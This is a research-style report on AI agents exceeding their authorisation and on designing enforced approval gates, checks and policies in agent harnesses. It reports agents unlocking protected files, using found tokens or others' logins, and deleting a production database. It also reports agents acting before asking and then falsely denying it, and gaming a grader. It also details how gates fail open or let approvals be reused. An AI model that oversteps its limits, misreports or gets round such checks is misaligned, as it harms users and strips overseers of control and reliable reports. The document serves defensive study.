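An agent that encounters a locked file or a rejected password has to work out whether something is broken or someone is keeping it out. Lim and Neo tested this by write-protecting the one file an agent needed. In 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, the agent tried to unlock the file or write to it another way.

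The models' descriptions suggest that they treated the lock as a fault. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, failed to unlock a file, then correctly identified the setting protecting it. It announced that it would clear this setting, did so, and carried on without mentioning the change to the user again. Someone skimming the log would have taken this for a routine repair.

A read-only file is ambiguous because its permissions may have been set by accident, and people fix such mistakes too. So Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer overstepped in any of their 100 sessions each, but Kimi K3 still did in 13. In one of those sessions, it described the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

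A plain written prohibition removed a behaviour that had been almost universal in two of the three models. This is the best result for instructions in any of these studies, and an operator who can't add a gate should write the prohibition down. It doesn't provide the guarantee that an approval rule needs, because the true violation rate could be nearly 3% even with no violations in 100 sessions. An operator who tested only Terra and DeepSeek also wouldn't have found that the behaviour persisted in Kimi.

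The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 also seems to have started with an obstacle. Jer Crane, the founder of the small software company, described the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it hit a problem with a credential. According to Futurism, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the company's live customer data and recent backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion happened on 24 April and took a single call and nine seconds.

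*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, so its assigned credentials apparently weren't what made the deletion possible. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the company hadn't realised the token allowed deletions, and that the data was eventually recovered.

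When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it said it had broken. If the list is accurate, the agent had instructions against what it did, and they didn't stop it. But a model writes a confession as it writes anything else, by continuing the text in front of it, so the confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Futurism and The Verge both warn that Crane's account relies on the confession. The sequence of events matters more. An agent with a valid token sent a delete request, and the deletion went ahead without a confirmation step. A token without permission to delete, or a rule at Railway that held such requests for approval, would have prevented the deletion whatever the model's reasons were.

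Dhuri's experiment deliberately put three agents in similar situations, this time with a gate. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. Each worked on small programming projects containing one of four temptations. In the first, a service refused a request that an old route marked "do not use" would have accepted. In the second, the agent's token had expired, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file, next to instructions for a destructive shortcut. The third was a planted instruction to send the token to another address, and the fourth was a recommendation to install an unknown software package. Dhuri had switched off all the agents' own permission prompts. For the first three temptations, a filter with no model in it blocked the forbidden requests before they reached the service.

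The agents sent forbidden requests in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked every request. All five runs were OpenCode's, and in one of them it tried seven times. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in their 60 runs. In all 30 gated runs where the service refused a request, the agents reported the refusal. By contrast, Lim and Neo's agents nearly always tried to get round locked files. One likely reason for the difference is that Dhuri's forbidden route carried a written warning, while the locked files at first carried none.

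The experiment was meant to test whether the rules file keeps agents from crossing such boundaries, and it couldn't. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but a script error left the gate on at these three boundaries in every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Because of the gate, no crossing succeeded in either group, so only the attempts can be compared. There were three attempts in 45 runs without the file and two in 45 runs with it, far too few to tell the groups apart. The only ungated runs at these boundaries used a neutral file with no relevant rules. In 7 of those 45 runs a forbidden request reached the service, which itself refused the requests in three of them.

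One smaller result is weak evidence that the rules file had an effect. OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five runs without the file. With the file, which told agents not to use credentials they hadn't been given, it tried to use the token once in five runs, and the gate blocked the attempt before the token reached the service. Dhuri says five runs are too few to establish an effect.

### Stretching earlier consent

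People give permission for a particular thing at a particular time, and a model may later apply it to something else. A supervisor might tell the shop's agent on Monday to refund a faulty batch of coffee machines without asking. By Friday the shop has replaced the batch, but Monday's message is still in the context, with no indication that it has expired. Zhang and colleagues include this situation among the 14 kinds of pressure in AuthorizationBench, along with cases where a user's standing setting conflicts with a newer instruction.

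In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent can't submit its work because its own login has failed, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching accounts might be risky, but switched anyway and submitted the work under the colleague's name. The simulated user objected to this use of the account and asked whether the agent could withdraw the submission or whether the user should handle it. The agent worked out that withdrawing it would mean using the colleague's account again, and went ahead, treating the request as permission to repeat what the user had just objected to.

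Agents misused the colleague's login in between 1 and 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. Those figures are probably too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login.

The same thing happens in real use. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that a user only asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running, but when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. Keeping a job running might well include restarting it, and restarting it might require a token on the other machine. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, but they lead the agent to do something the user never considered.

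The evidence for this cause is mostly individual cases like these, so it is hard to say how much of the overall rate it explains. It overlaps with reading the scope too broadly, but here somebody did approve something, which makes the mistake harder to spot afterwards. A supervisor reading the log will find an approval and has to notice that it was for a different action.

### Asking first and asking afterwards

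In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped less often when they consulted the simulated user before finishing the task. They did so in 31.8% of runs and overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject area. This is consistent with the idea that agents overstep because they misjudge what the user wants.

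This is a correlation, and there are good reasons to doubt that asking accounts for all of it. The agents chose when to ask, and an agent that notices it is close to a limit is more likely both to ask and to hold back whatever the answer. Some tasks may make the limit easier to notice, and adjusting for subject area doesn't remove that difference. The user was also unrealistically good, because it was always available and had instructions to refuse every forbidden action the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking. A direct test would force the agent to ask in randomly chosen runs and compare those runs with the others.

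In 313 of the runs where an agent overstepped, it also asked the user something at some point. In 214 of these (68.4%), it asked only after taking the unauthorised action.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, found that asking for permission after acting often precedes a false report. They tested four models with publicly available weights on pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single fact, such as the status of a ticket, which decides whether the agent may take a certain action. After reading that fact, the models took the action without permission in 2% to 13% of runs. Some then asked for permission as though they hadn't yet acted. When the answer was no, they reported that they had been unable to take the action, although they had already taken it.

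In the shop, the agent would refund 740 dollars and then ask the supervisor for permission. The supervisor would say no, and the agent would report that it hadn't issued the refund. Both the request and the report would look proper to the supervisor, and only the payment service's records would show that the money had gone.

Across 1,081 violations, the agent's final report was false 70% of the time when it had asked for permission after the violation, and 8% of the time when it hadn't. These raw figures overstate the link, because one model, Muse, made many of the late requests and gave false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked. After adjusting for model and task type, Fayyazi and colleagues found that a false report was 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

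They also looked at four older models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a customer-service test. For 26% of the 227 changes that broke the company's policy, the agent first told the customer something untrue that made the change look permitted, for example that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did this before the 667 changes that the policy allowed.

More recent models have had trouble staying within their authority and reporting what they did. Fayyazi and colleagues quote OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the company shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model before release because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported back to the user. They also cite an analysis of coding agents in everyday use, which found that some had merged changes into a project without authorisation and falsely claimed that someone had approved them.

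When Fayyazi and colleagues inserted an accurate log of the agent's actions just before it wrote its report, the share of false reports after a late request fell only from 80% to 71%. Because the agent's account may be wrong, a shop that wants to know whether a supervisor approved a refund, and whether the approval came before the payment, has to check the harness's or payment service's records.

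## How a check in code handles a proposed action

The shop's agent has looked up the order for the broken coffee machine and outputs a tool call for a $740 refund. An enforced gate runs a fixed series of steps before any money moves. The harness first parses the call, turning the model's text into a tool name and named values for the customer, order, amount and currency. If the text doesn't parse, perhaps because the amount reads "about 740", the harness should return an error to the model rather than guess.

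The harness then passes the parsed call to the check. The check is a function that takes the tool, the arguments and the current state of the system, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, ask or deny. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, a program for running coding agents, writes it as *d*(*u*, *σ*), where *u* is the proposed call and *σ* is the state, including the session's settings and the rules in force. For the shop, the function could look like this:

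```
verdict(tool, args, state):
    if tool == "look_up_order":               return ALLOW
    if tool != "refund":                      return DENY
    if args.currency != "USD":                return DENY
    if args.amount is not a positive number:  return DENY
    total = state.refunded_so_far(args.order) + args.amount
    if total > 500:                           return ASK
    return ALLOW
```

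The coffee machine refund reaches the check on the total, which is 0 + 740, and the function returns ASK. It returns DENY for a tool that the programmer forgot about and for a refund in pounds.

The arguments come from the model, so the function uses them only to find out what the agent wants to do. It reads the amount already refunded from the payment service's records, which the model can't write to. It adds up the refunds on each order, so it also catches a large refund split into smaller ones. A first refund of 370 dollars passes, but a second one brings the total to 740 and goes to a supervisor.

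This works only if the harness finishes with one refund before it checks the next. A model can output several calls at once, and if the harness checks both 370-dollar refunds before paying either, it finds a previous total of zero each time and allows both. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a monitor that avoids this by handling one tool call at a time and deducting from the agent's remaining allowance before the tool runs.

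### When two rules match the same call

A harness may have dozens of rules written by different people, and sometimes two of them match the same call. The harness in Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. A rule that denies every command beginning with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists files, even if another rule allows exactly that command. This can be inconvenient, but it means that nobody can weaken a deny rule by adding an allow rule elsewhere.

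The order also determines whether a person gets asked. Programmers who build agents with Anthropic's toolkit can supply a function that puts a request to a person. The toolkit runs this function last of six steps, after the allow rules, and skips it if an earlier step approves the call. Suppose the shop puts its 500-dollar question in this function and also adds the refund tool to the list of allowed tools. The harness will then pay every refund without asking anyone, even if the function's code is correct.

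Amazon's cloud division, AWS, enforces rules at a gateway, a separate service between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the gateway runs outside the agent's code and evaluates every action that passes through it, so the rules hold however a programmer builds the agent. The rules don't cover actions that bypass the gateway.

Cedar is a language for writing permission rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that permits a refund only if the user is called John and the amount is below 500 dollars. The name comes from the user's login token, so the model can't supply it. Cedar allows a call if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, and it denies all other calls.

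The rule in the example has a small error. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the gateway refuses a refund of exactly $500. The error at least leads to a refusal, which John would presumably notice and complain about.

Cedar has no "ask" verdict, so a shop that uses it has to build the approval step from allow and deny. It could permit the agent to make refunds below $500, and permit larger ones only when the request comes from a separate approval application with its own login. That application would send the request after a supervisor agreed to it. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes an extension of Cedar called Dogwood, whose rules can depend on what happened earlier in the same session.

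Metis runs its checks in a longer order. It first checks whether the session is in planning mode, in which the agent may not change anything, so an old permission can't authorise a change. It then applies the file-path and secret checks that no setting can turn off, then the ordinary rules, then a check that the action stays inside the working area, and finally the session's default. When ordinary rules conflict, Metis resolves the conflict by who set them and how recently. A newer permission can therefore presumably override an older prohibition of the same standing, which can't happen in Claude Code.

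| System | Verdicts | When rules conflict | When no rule matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Allow, ask, deny | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | Depends on the session's mode |
| AWS gateway | Allow, deny | Forbid beats permit | Deny |
| Metis | Allow, ask, deny | Authority and recency decide | Depends on the working area, then the session's mode |
| Agenra | Allow, pause, deny | An explicit deny beats everything | Deny |

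Yu tested the decision function in Metis on ten hand-written cases, one permitted and one forbidden change for each of five ways of calling a tool. The function judged all ten correctly. The test shows that all five ways of calling a tool lead to the same function, but ten cases are too few to show much about unusual calls, and Yu didn't execute any of the actions.

Text that a program can't interpret is a problem for any of these orders. Shell commands are especially difficult because people can write the same command in many ways. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts a person about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. A check also has to handle missing values. Claude Code's deny and ask rules can match a particular value of an argument, but not an argument that the model leaves out. The shop's function has to explicitly reject a refund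 with no amount, or a call could avoid the limit by omitting the amount.

### Holding the call and asking a person

After an "ask" verdict, the harness saves the call and stops. A supervisor might take hours to reply, so the program must be able to pause without keeping everything running. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a workflow service that pauses the job and issues a token identifying the paused step. An approval application receives the token, shows the request to the supervisor, and returns the token with a yes or a no. The application holds the credentials for restarting the job, so the supervisor doesn't need them.

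The supervisor should see the values that the harness will execute. If the screen shows only the model's description, such as "routine refund for a delivery problem", the supervisor can't check the customer, order or amount. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. The reasoning can help, but a fraudster's delivery note may have shaped it, so the screen should show it separately from the customer, order and amount, which the code can take from the saved call and the shop's own records.

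*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which compared approval mechanisms in toolkits for running agents, found that every toolkit with structured arguments left the programmer to display them.

The model may have output other calls alongside the refund, such as an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. Metis settles every question in the batch before starting any of the actions, so the email can't go out while the supervisor is still deciding. But if the supervisor refuses the refund, the email may still be permitted. The shop would need another rule to stop it, or would need the agent to write the email after learning the refund's result.

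A supervisor may also want to approve only part of a request. Claude Code lets people attach a comment to their answer, but if the answer is yes, it runs the action before sending the comment to the model. Someone who approves a 740-dollar refund with the comment "but only pay 500" has therefore approved the full 740 dollars. It is safer to answer no and give the comment as the reason, so that the agent can make a new request for 500 dollars.

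After the supervisor answers, the approval application writes a record. AWS's list of what to record includes the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and response, the operation and the decision. The agent's report can't replace this record because the report may be false.

### What an approval must be tied to

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund of 700 dollars to a customer, but the call that reaches the payment step is for 7,000. The model could have added a zero if the harness had it output the call again after the approval, or someone with access to the saved conversation could have edited the amount while the supervisor was deciding. If the harness stored only that the supervisor approved, it will pay 7,000 dollars.

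A safer harness stores what the supervisor said yes to:

```
approval 8841
    tool:      refund
    args:      customer C-118, order 5521, 700.00 USD
    approver:  supervisor 4
    expires:   14:17
    used:      no
```

Before paying, it compares the call with this record:

```
redeem(approval, call, now):
    if call.tool != approval.tool:  return REFUSE
    if call.args != approval.args:  return REFUSE
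    if approval.used:               return REFUSE
    if now > approval.expires:      return REFUSE
    approval.used = yes             # save this before paying
    return EXECUTE
```

The call for 7,000 dollars arrives at 14:05. Its arguments differ from those in the record, so the harness refuses it and the approval remains unused. A call for 700 dollars to the right customer arrives at 14:06, and the harness marks the approval as used and pays. If the agent repeats the call at 14:07, the harness refuses it because the approval has already been used. If the first valid call had not arrived until 15:00, the harness would have refused it because the approval had expired, and the supervisor would have had to look at the case again.

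The harness should also run the verdict function again just before it pays. While the request was waiting, someone may have refunded the order by hand, or a manager may have banned refunds on that product. In Agenra, an approval never overrides the other rules, so even if a person approves sending a confidential report, the monitor won't send it to a place that accepts only public data.

Bank customers in Europe already rely on a similar mechanism. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) covers the codes with which people confirm electronic payments. Each code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and any change to either invalidates it. Payment providers must also make the payer aware of both and protect the displayed information against tampering. Article 4 adds that providers may accept each code only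 once and that codes must be impossible to forge. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its introduction mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options.

The rule for batches is looser. When a payer approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total and to the list of payees. Under that wording, a code for 700 dollars to one customer and 50 to another would still match if someone swapped the amounts. A shop that lets supervisors approve refunds in batches should store each customer's amount.

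Many agent toolkits don't meet even the basic requirement. *Approve What, Exactly?* examined whether an approval was tied to the action that followed, which it could measure in eight toolkits. Three passed, one passed partially and four failed. OpenAI's toolkit rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed since the approval. LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved conversation when it resumes, so anyone who controls that conversation can substitute a different action. In CrewAI, code that runs later can change arguments that earlier code approved.

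In five toolkits, someone could also use an approval twice by restoring an earlier copy of the run and resuming it, because the record of whether the approval had been used was restored too. The approval had no expiry time and no unique number that an outside system could mark as used. No toolkit appeared to produce a signed approval that a third party could verify, so a shop that wants its payment service to check approvals independently would have to build that itself. These results describe the mechanisms as documented, and a careful programmer can add the missing checks.

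Comparing arguments is not enough when an argument only names something that can change. Suppose a supervisor approves sending the file `refunds.csv` to the bank, and the agent then rewrites the file. The call still matches the approval, but it now sends different contents. Claude Code handles a narrow version of this problem. When one of its file tools opens an approved file, the tool checks that the path still leads to the location the harness approved, in case someone has redirected it. AutoGen, another toolkit, runs exactly the code that the person approved.

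Agenra goes further by storing each intermediate result as a value that can't change and tying the approval to that value. If the agent edits a summary after a person has approved sending it, the monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks an identical summary that the agent produces later, because the new copy counts as a different value. This would be stricter than most shops need, since a supervisor who approved 700 dollars doesn't care whether the agent calculated the figure twice.

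The harness can mark an approval as used before or after it makes the payment. If it marks the approval afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves the approval open, and a retry can pay the customer twice. If it marks the approval first, as in the pseudocode and in Agenra, a failed payment uses up the approval and the supervisor has to approve again. Marking it first is better for refunds, because an extra approval request does less harm than a duplicate payment.

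Standing approvals are meant to be used more than once. Claude Code can offer "don't ask again" for commands such as `npm test`, and saves the answer as a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project. It offers this only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command, resource or form of argument, keeping it revocable, and either excluding higher-risk operations or having someone reconfirm them regularly. A standing approval for "refunds to this customer" would have let the 7,000-dollar call through.

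### Who may write the rules and give approvals

The check fails if the agent can change the rules or approve its own requests. In the design by Shivakumar and colleagues, the agent may propose calls, but only the application that runs it may change the policy or issue approvals. Each action also needs permission from two separate lists, the user's and the application's. If the user allows two refunds and the application allows one, the monitor refuses the second.

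Claude Code similarly distinguishes between the people and files that can supply rules. Company administrators can set rules that nobody lower down can override. A project downloaded from the internet may come with its own rules file. Claude Code applies that file's deny and ask rules immediately, because they only restrict the agent, but applies its allow rules only after the user has said that they trust the project.

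This protection has gaps. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the agent can write without asking to `.claude`, the folder that holds the project's rules. Anthropic says to use this mode only in isolated environments. Users can also install add-ons called mods, which can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no administrator settings and no login from one of Anthropic's business plans.

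The part of Agenra that checks calls is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program. One result is that every protected call the monitor sends to a tool has passed the ordinary rules and used up an approval for exactly that operation and those arguments. No approval can start two calls, even if the first one fails.

This is a much stronger assurance than testing could give, but it covers only part of the system. Ordinary Python code translates the policy, carries calls to the Lean core and then runs the tools. Shivakumar and colleagues didn't verify that code, so a bug there could cause the system to run a different call from the one the core checked. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time, that every relevant action passes through the monitor, and that tools do only what their descriptions declare. The agent and the approval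 functions are separated only within a single Python process, so a shop that gave its agent a tool for running arbitrary Python in that process would undermine the separation.

The proofs concern only whether the monitor enforces the policy as written. They don't show that the policy is right, and they don't cover the reviewer's judgement. One of the test policies let an agent send a public summary of a private report to a colleague called Alice. It required that the text be public, but not that it come from the step that removed the private parts. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had made in earlier tests, this policy admitted five with text from somewhere else. They added a rule about the text's origin, which rejected all five. An agent could still put an attacker's document through the same removal step and send the result, and closing that gap took another rule.

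Relaxing one rule in a policy can block a legitimate action as well as allow an unwanted one. Suppose the shop permits one refund on order B and one on order A, and the monitor uses the first permission in the list that fits. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either order. If the agent refunds order A, that refund uses up the widened permission, and the monitor will block the legitimate refund on order B. It will also allow a second refund on order A, because the other permission is still unused.

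Agenra includes a tool that checks whether a policy change breaks any previously permitted sequence of actions. On 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that broke no sequence and none of the 30 that did. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two broke no permitted sequence but allowed a second send.

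### When the check breaks or nobody answers

The shop's verdict function uses the amount the shop has already refunded on the order. If the payment service is down, the function can't calculate the total. It could fail open by treating the missing figure as zero, or fail closed by returning DENY. Programmers often don't choose deliberately, and then the result depends on how the surrounding software handles errors.

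In Claude Code, hooks fail open by default. Hooks are programs that users write and the harness runs at set moments, such as before each tool call. The built-in rules match text and don't compare numbers, so a 500-dollar limit would need a hook. Anthropic warns that if a hook crashes, takes too long or doesn't exist, the call normally continues to the remaining permission checks. If the shop mistypes the location of its script and has otherwise allowed the refund tool, the agent can issue refunds of any size, and the only sign is an error notice in the transcript.

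Even a hook that runs can fail open by accident. A program returns a number when it ends, and by convention 1 means failure. Claude Code blocks the call if the hook returns 2, but if the hook returns 1 and prints no valid decision, the call goes ahead.

Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users have been able to set a hook to block the call whenever the hook fails. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving the hook's script missing and asking the agent to run a harmless command. Claude Code should block the command if the setting is on and run it if the setting is off. Every approval gate should be tested this way, because a gate that lets calls through when it fails can look normal until it breaks.

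The default can also change without anyone editing the rules. On Windows computers without the program Git Bash, some failed hooks block the call. If someone installs Git Bash, the same failures no longer block it unless the user has explicitly set what happens when a hook fails.

Failing open is sometimes a deliberate choice. In Metis, users can choose a mode that skips most permission questions. Some fixed checks still apply in this mode, and a model screens some calls, but if the model returns an error, the call goes ahead. Yu justifies this on the grounds that the user explicitly chose the mode.

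Reviewers fail to answer more often than programs crash. AWS recommends a time limit on every request, after which the system asks a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Anthropic's toolkit has a mode for unattended agents that refuses almost every request that would otherwise go to a person. A late answer shouldn't revive the request, because the agent may have told the customer something else by then.

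Refusing is a good default for refunds because the shop can still pay the customer tomorrow. It is a worse default when waiting causes harm, such as when an agent asks to shut down a server that is leaking customer data. For such actions, the operator might let the agent proceed and notify a person, or keep a second reviewer on call. The operator has to decide how to handle each kind of action before the gate goes into use.

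## What enforced limits do to an agent's results and costs

In one 2026 experiment, an agent finished more work when code could refuse its actions. In another, all twelve agents finished less and cost more to run. The results differ mainly because the code refused different kinds of action.

### An airline desk where refusals helped

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer service and another model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow, but the airline's tools don't enforce it. If the agent tries to cancel a booking when the policy forbids it, the tool cancels the booking and returns no error. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one. The main agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model. In 78% of its failures,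 the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the airline would have seen no sign of the problem in the log.

They then put four checks between the agent and the tools. One refused cancellations that the policy didn't allow, based on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. The others covered baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. Like the shop's verdict function, the checks used the proposed call and the stored data, but they could only allow or refuse the call. The agent received a reason for each refusal and could try something else.

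With these checks, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs. In a replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain is therefore unlikely to be luck, but all the runs used the same 50 tasks, so it is less clear how much the checks would help with other tasks.

The improvement came mostly from the 26 tasks where a check refused something. Success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 26% of tasks, up from 8%. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The check read the booking record, so the lie did not affect it.

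The checks varied a lot in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check refused 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check refused 42, only two of them correctly. They credit the cancellation check with almost all of the gain. The evidence for this is weak, because removing that check from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points. But removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, so they don't seem to have helped. These differences between checks are a good reason to audit the refusals of any new one.

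Unlike a well-designed approval gate, the system failed open, so a check that crashed couldn't cause a false refusal.

A stronger model, gpt-5.2, went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same checks. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to one of 20.8. Both models are old now, and a newer one that breaks the policy less often would have less to gain. The checks did not help at a simulated retail desk, where the tools already refuse forbidden actions. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a bug in the checks, though the difference could be chance.

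Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar benefit on the airline tasks with a program that turns a written policy into checks. With the open model Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. With gemma-4-26B, it rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. This second gain, measured on single runs, could be due to chance, but the model's gain in succeeding two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant.

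The Llama result suggests why refusals help here. The agent changed the database 413 times in 250 runs without the checks, and only 28 times with them. It passed about 117 runs with the checks, so at least 89 of those involved no change. In many airline tasks, then, the correct outcome is to leave the database alone, which gives an agent that can't make forbidden changes a big advantage.

### Coding agents under company security rules

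*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairings of a model and a harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, such as compiling software or setting up a server. Each pairing attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy gave the agent administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The middle policy removed the administrator rights. The strictest also limited internet access to 205 domains and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced these limits, and the agents learned of them only from ordinary error messages.

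Under the strictest policy, the success rate of every pairing fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Seven tasks had become impossible. Six required the agent to put files in places that were now read-only, and the seventh required a file from a website that wasn't on the list. Agents still "passed" the seventh task 13 times by submitting the number the grader expected. In at least one of these runs, the agent never obtained the file and may have memorised the answer in training.

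On the 82 tasks that were still possible, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the drop came from 32 tasks where the strictest policy blocked the benchmark's reference solution, so Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new one that complied. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times as high. On the other 50, where the reference solution still worked, success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%.

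The headline losses are slightly too large because some graders searched the wrong place. On one task, agents compiled a program in their own folder, as instructed, but the grader searched only the system's folders and failed every run. A corrected grader passed 80.6% of those runs.

### Refusing a mistake and refusing a necessary step

In the airline tasks, the refused action would usually have made the task fail. When a check stops a forbidden cancellation, the database stays correct and the agent can still succeed, sometimes without doing anything else. In the coding tasks, the refused action was often a step towards the goal, such as installing a compiler that the agent still needed after the refusal.

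Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, observed both effects in one experiment. They wrote 23 coding tasks and planted material in each meant to lure the agent into an unauthorised action, such as uploading a password as a supposed release step. They ran six harnesses with the same model, GLM-5.2, and switched one security setting at a time on or off. Code then checked separately how much of the user's task the agent had completed and how many of the attacker's goals it had carried out.

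| Setting switched on | User's task: checks passed | Attacker's goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Limits on file locations | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |

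Each setting had its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the settings. They do show that a limit's effect on the user's task depends on what the limit takes away. Network isolation made agents fail 162 more checks on the user's task, and 161 of those checks needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install a software package, and the installation also ran a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. Cutting off the network stopped both the installation and the transfer of data to the attacker.

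The list of forbidden commands had the opposite effect. The planted material told agents to copy signing keys as part of their validation work. Without the list, some agents did so, and their reports were invalid because they contained the keys. The list blocked the copying, and the reports passed.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that let agents read records but not change anything. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% across seven subject areas. In telecom, where the tasks rarely required a change, it stayed at about 75%.

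Sankar and colleagues also ran five small Qwen models on τ²-bench with a less restrictive set of checks, and success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. This is consistent with the airline results because the checks had few failures to prevent. Without them, the agents took forbidden actions that took effect in only 28 of 1,390 runs.

Checks can also have a benefit that raw success rates don't show. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, Yu and colleagues found a success rate of 52.4% without their checks and 50.2% with them, a difference that could be chance. But 52 of the 239 successful runs without the checks had broken the policy, compared with 11 of 229 with them. The share of all runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of this gain disappears if the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several changes.

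The same distinction explains why a limit fitted to the task can have little effect on how often an agent succeeds. In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. Agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with these policies and 45 without. The policies that blocked tasks often relied on wrong guesses about the data or workflow, and sometimes left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

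An operator can estimate how much legitimate work a check would block before switching it on, by running it over records of past work that went well. Yu and colleagues did this with a draft telecom rule and found that it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The rule had passed all their automatic tests for badly formed rules. The online shop could run its refund check over last month's legitimate refunds.

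### How agents react to a refusal

The checks themselves take almost no time. Yu and colleagues measured about three microseconds per decision. The agent's next steps can take far longer.

Some agents retry when they are refused. In the coding experiment, runs that hit the network block had 10.5 refused connections on average, and one run had 171. About 62% of the refused connections were repeat attempts to reach an address the system had already blocked in that run. The model didn't choose all of these retries, because programs that install software often retry automatically. In one task at the airline desk, the agent also kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

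Other agents look for a way around the limits. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under both the loosest and the strictest policies. Under the strictest policy, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built its own workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source code when it couldn't install them. On one task the workarounds succeeded, and the success rate stayed at about 84%. On the other, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and the failed runs cost about as much as the successful ones.

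Under the strictest policy, the share of runs across the 82 possible tasks in which the agent gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. An operator who tightens a policy may therefore need to allow more time and money per task and check finished work more carefully.

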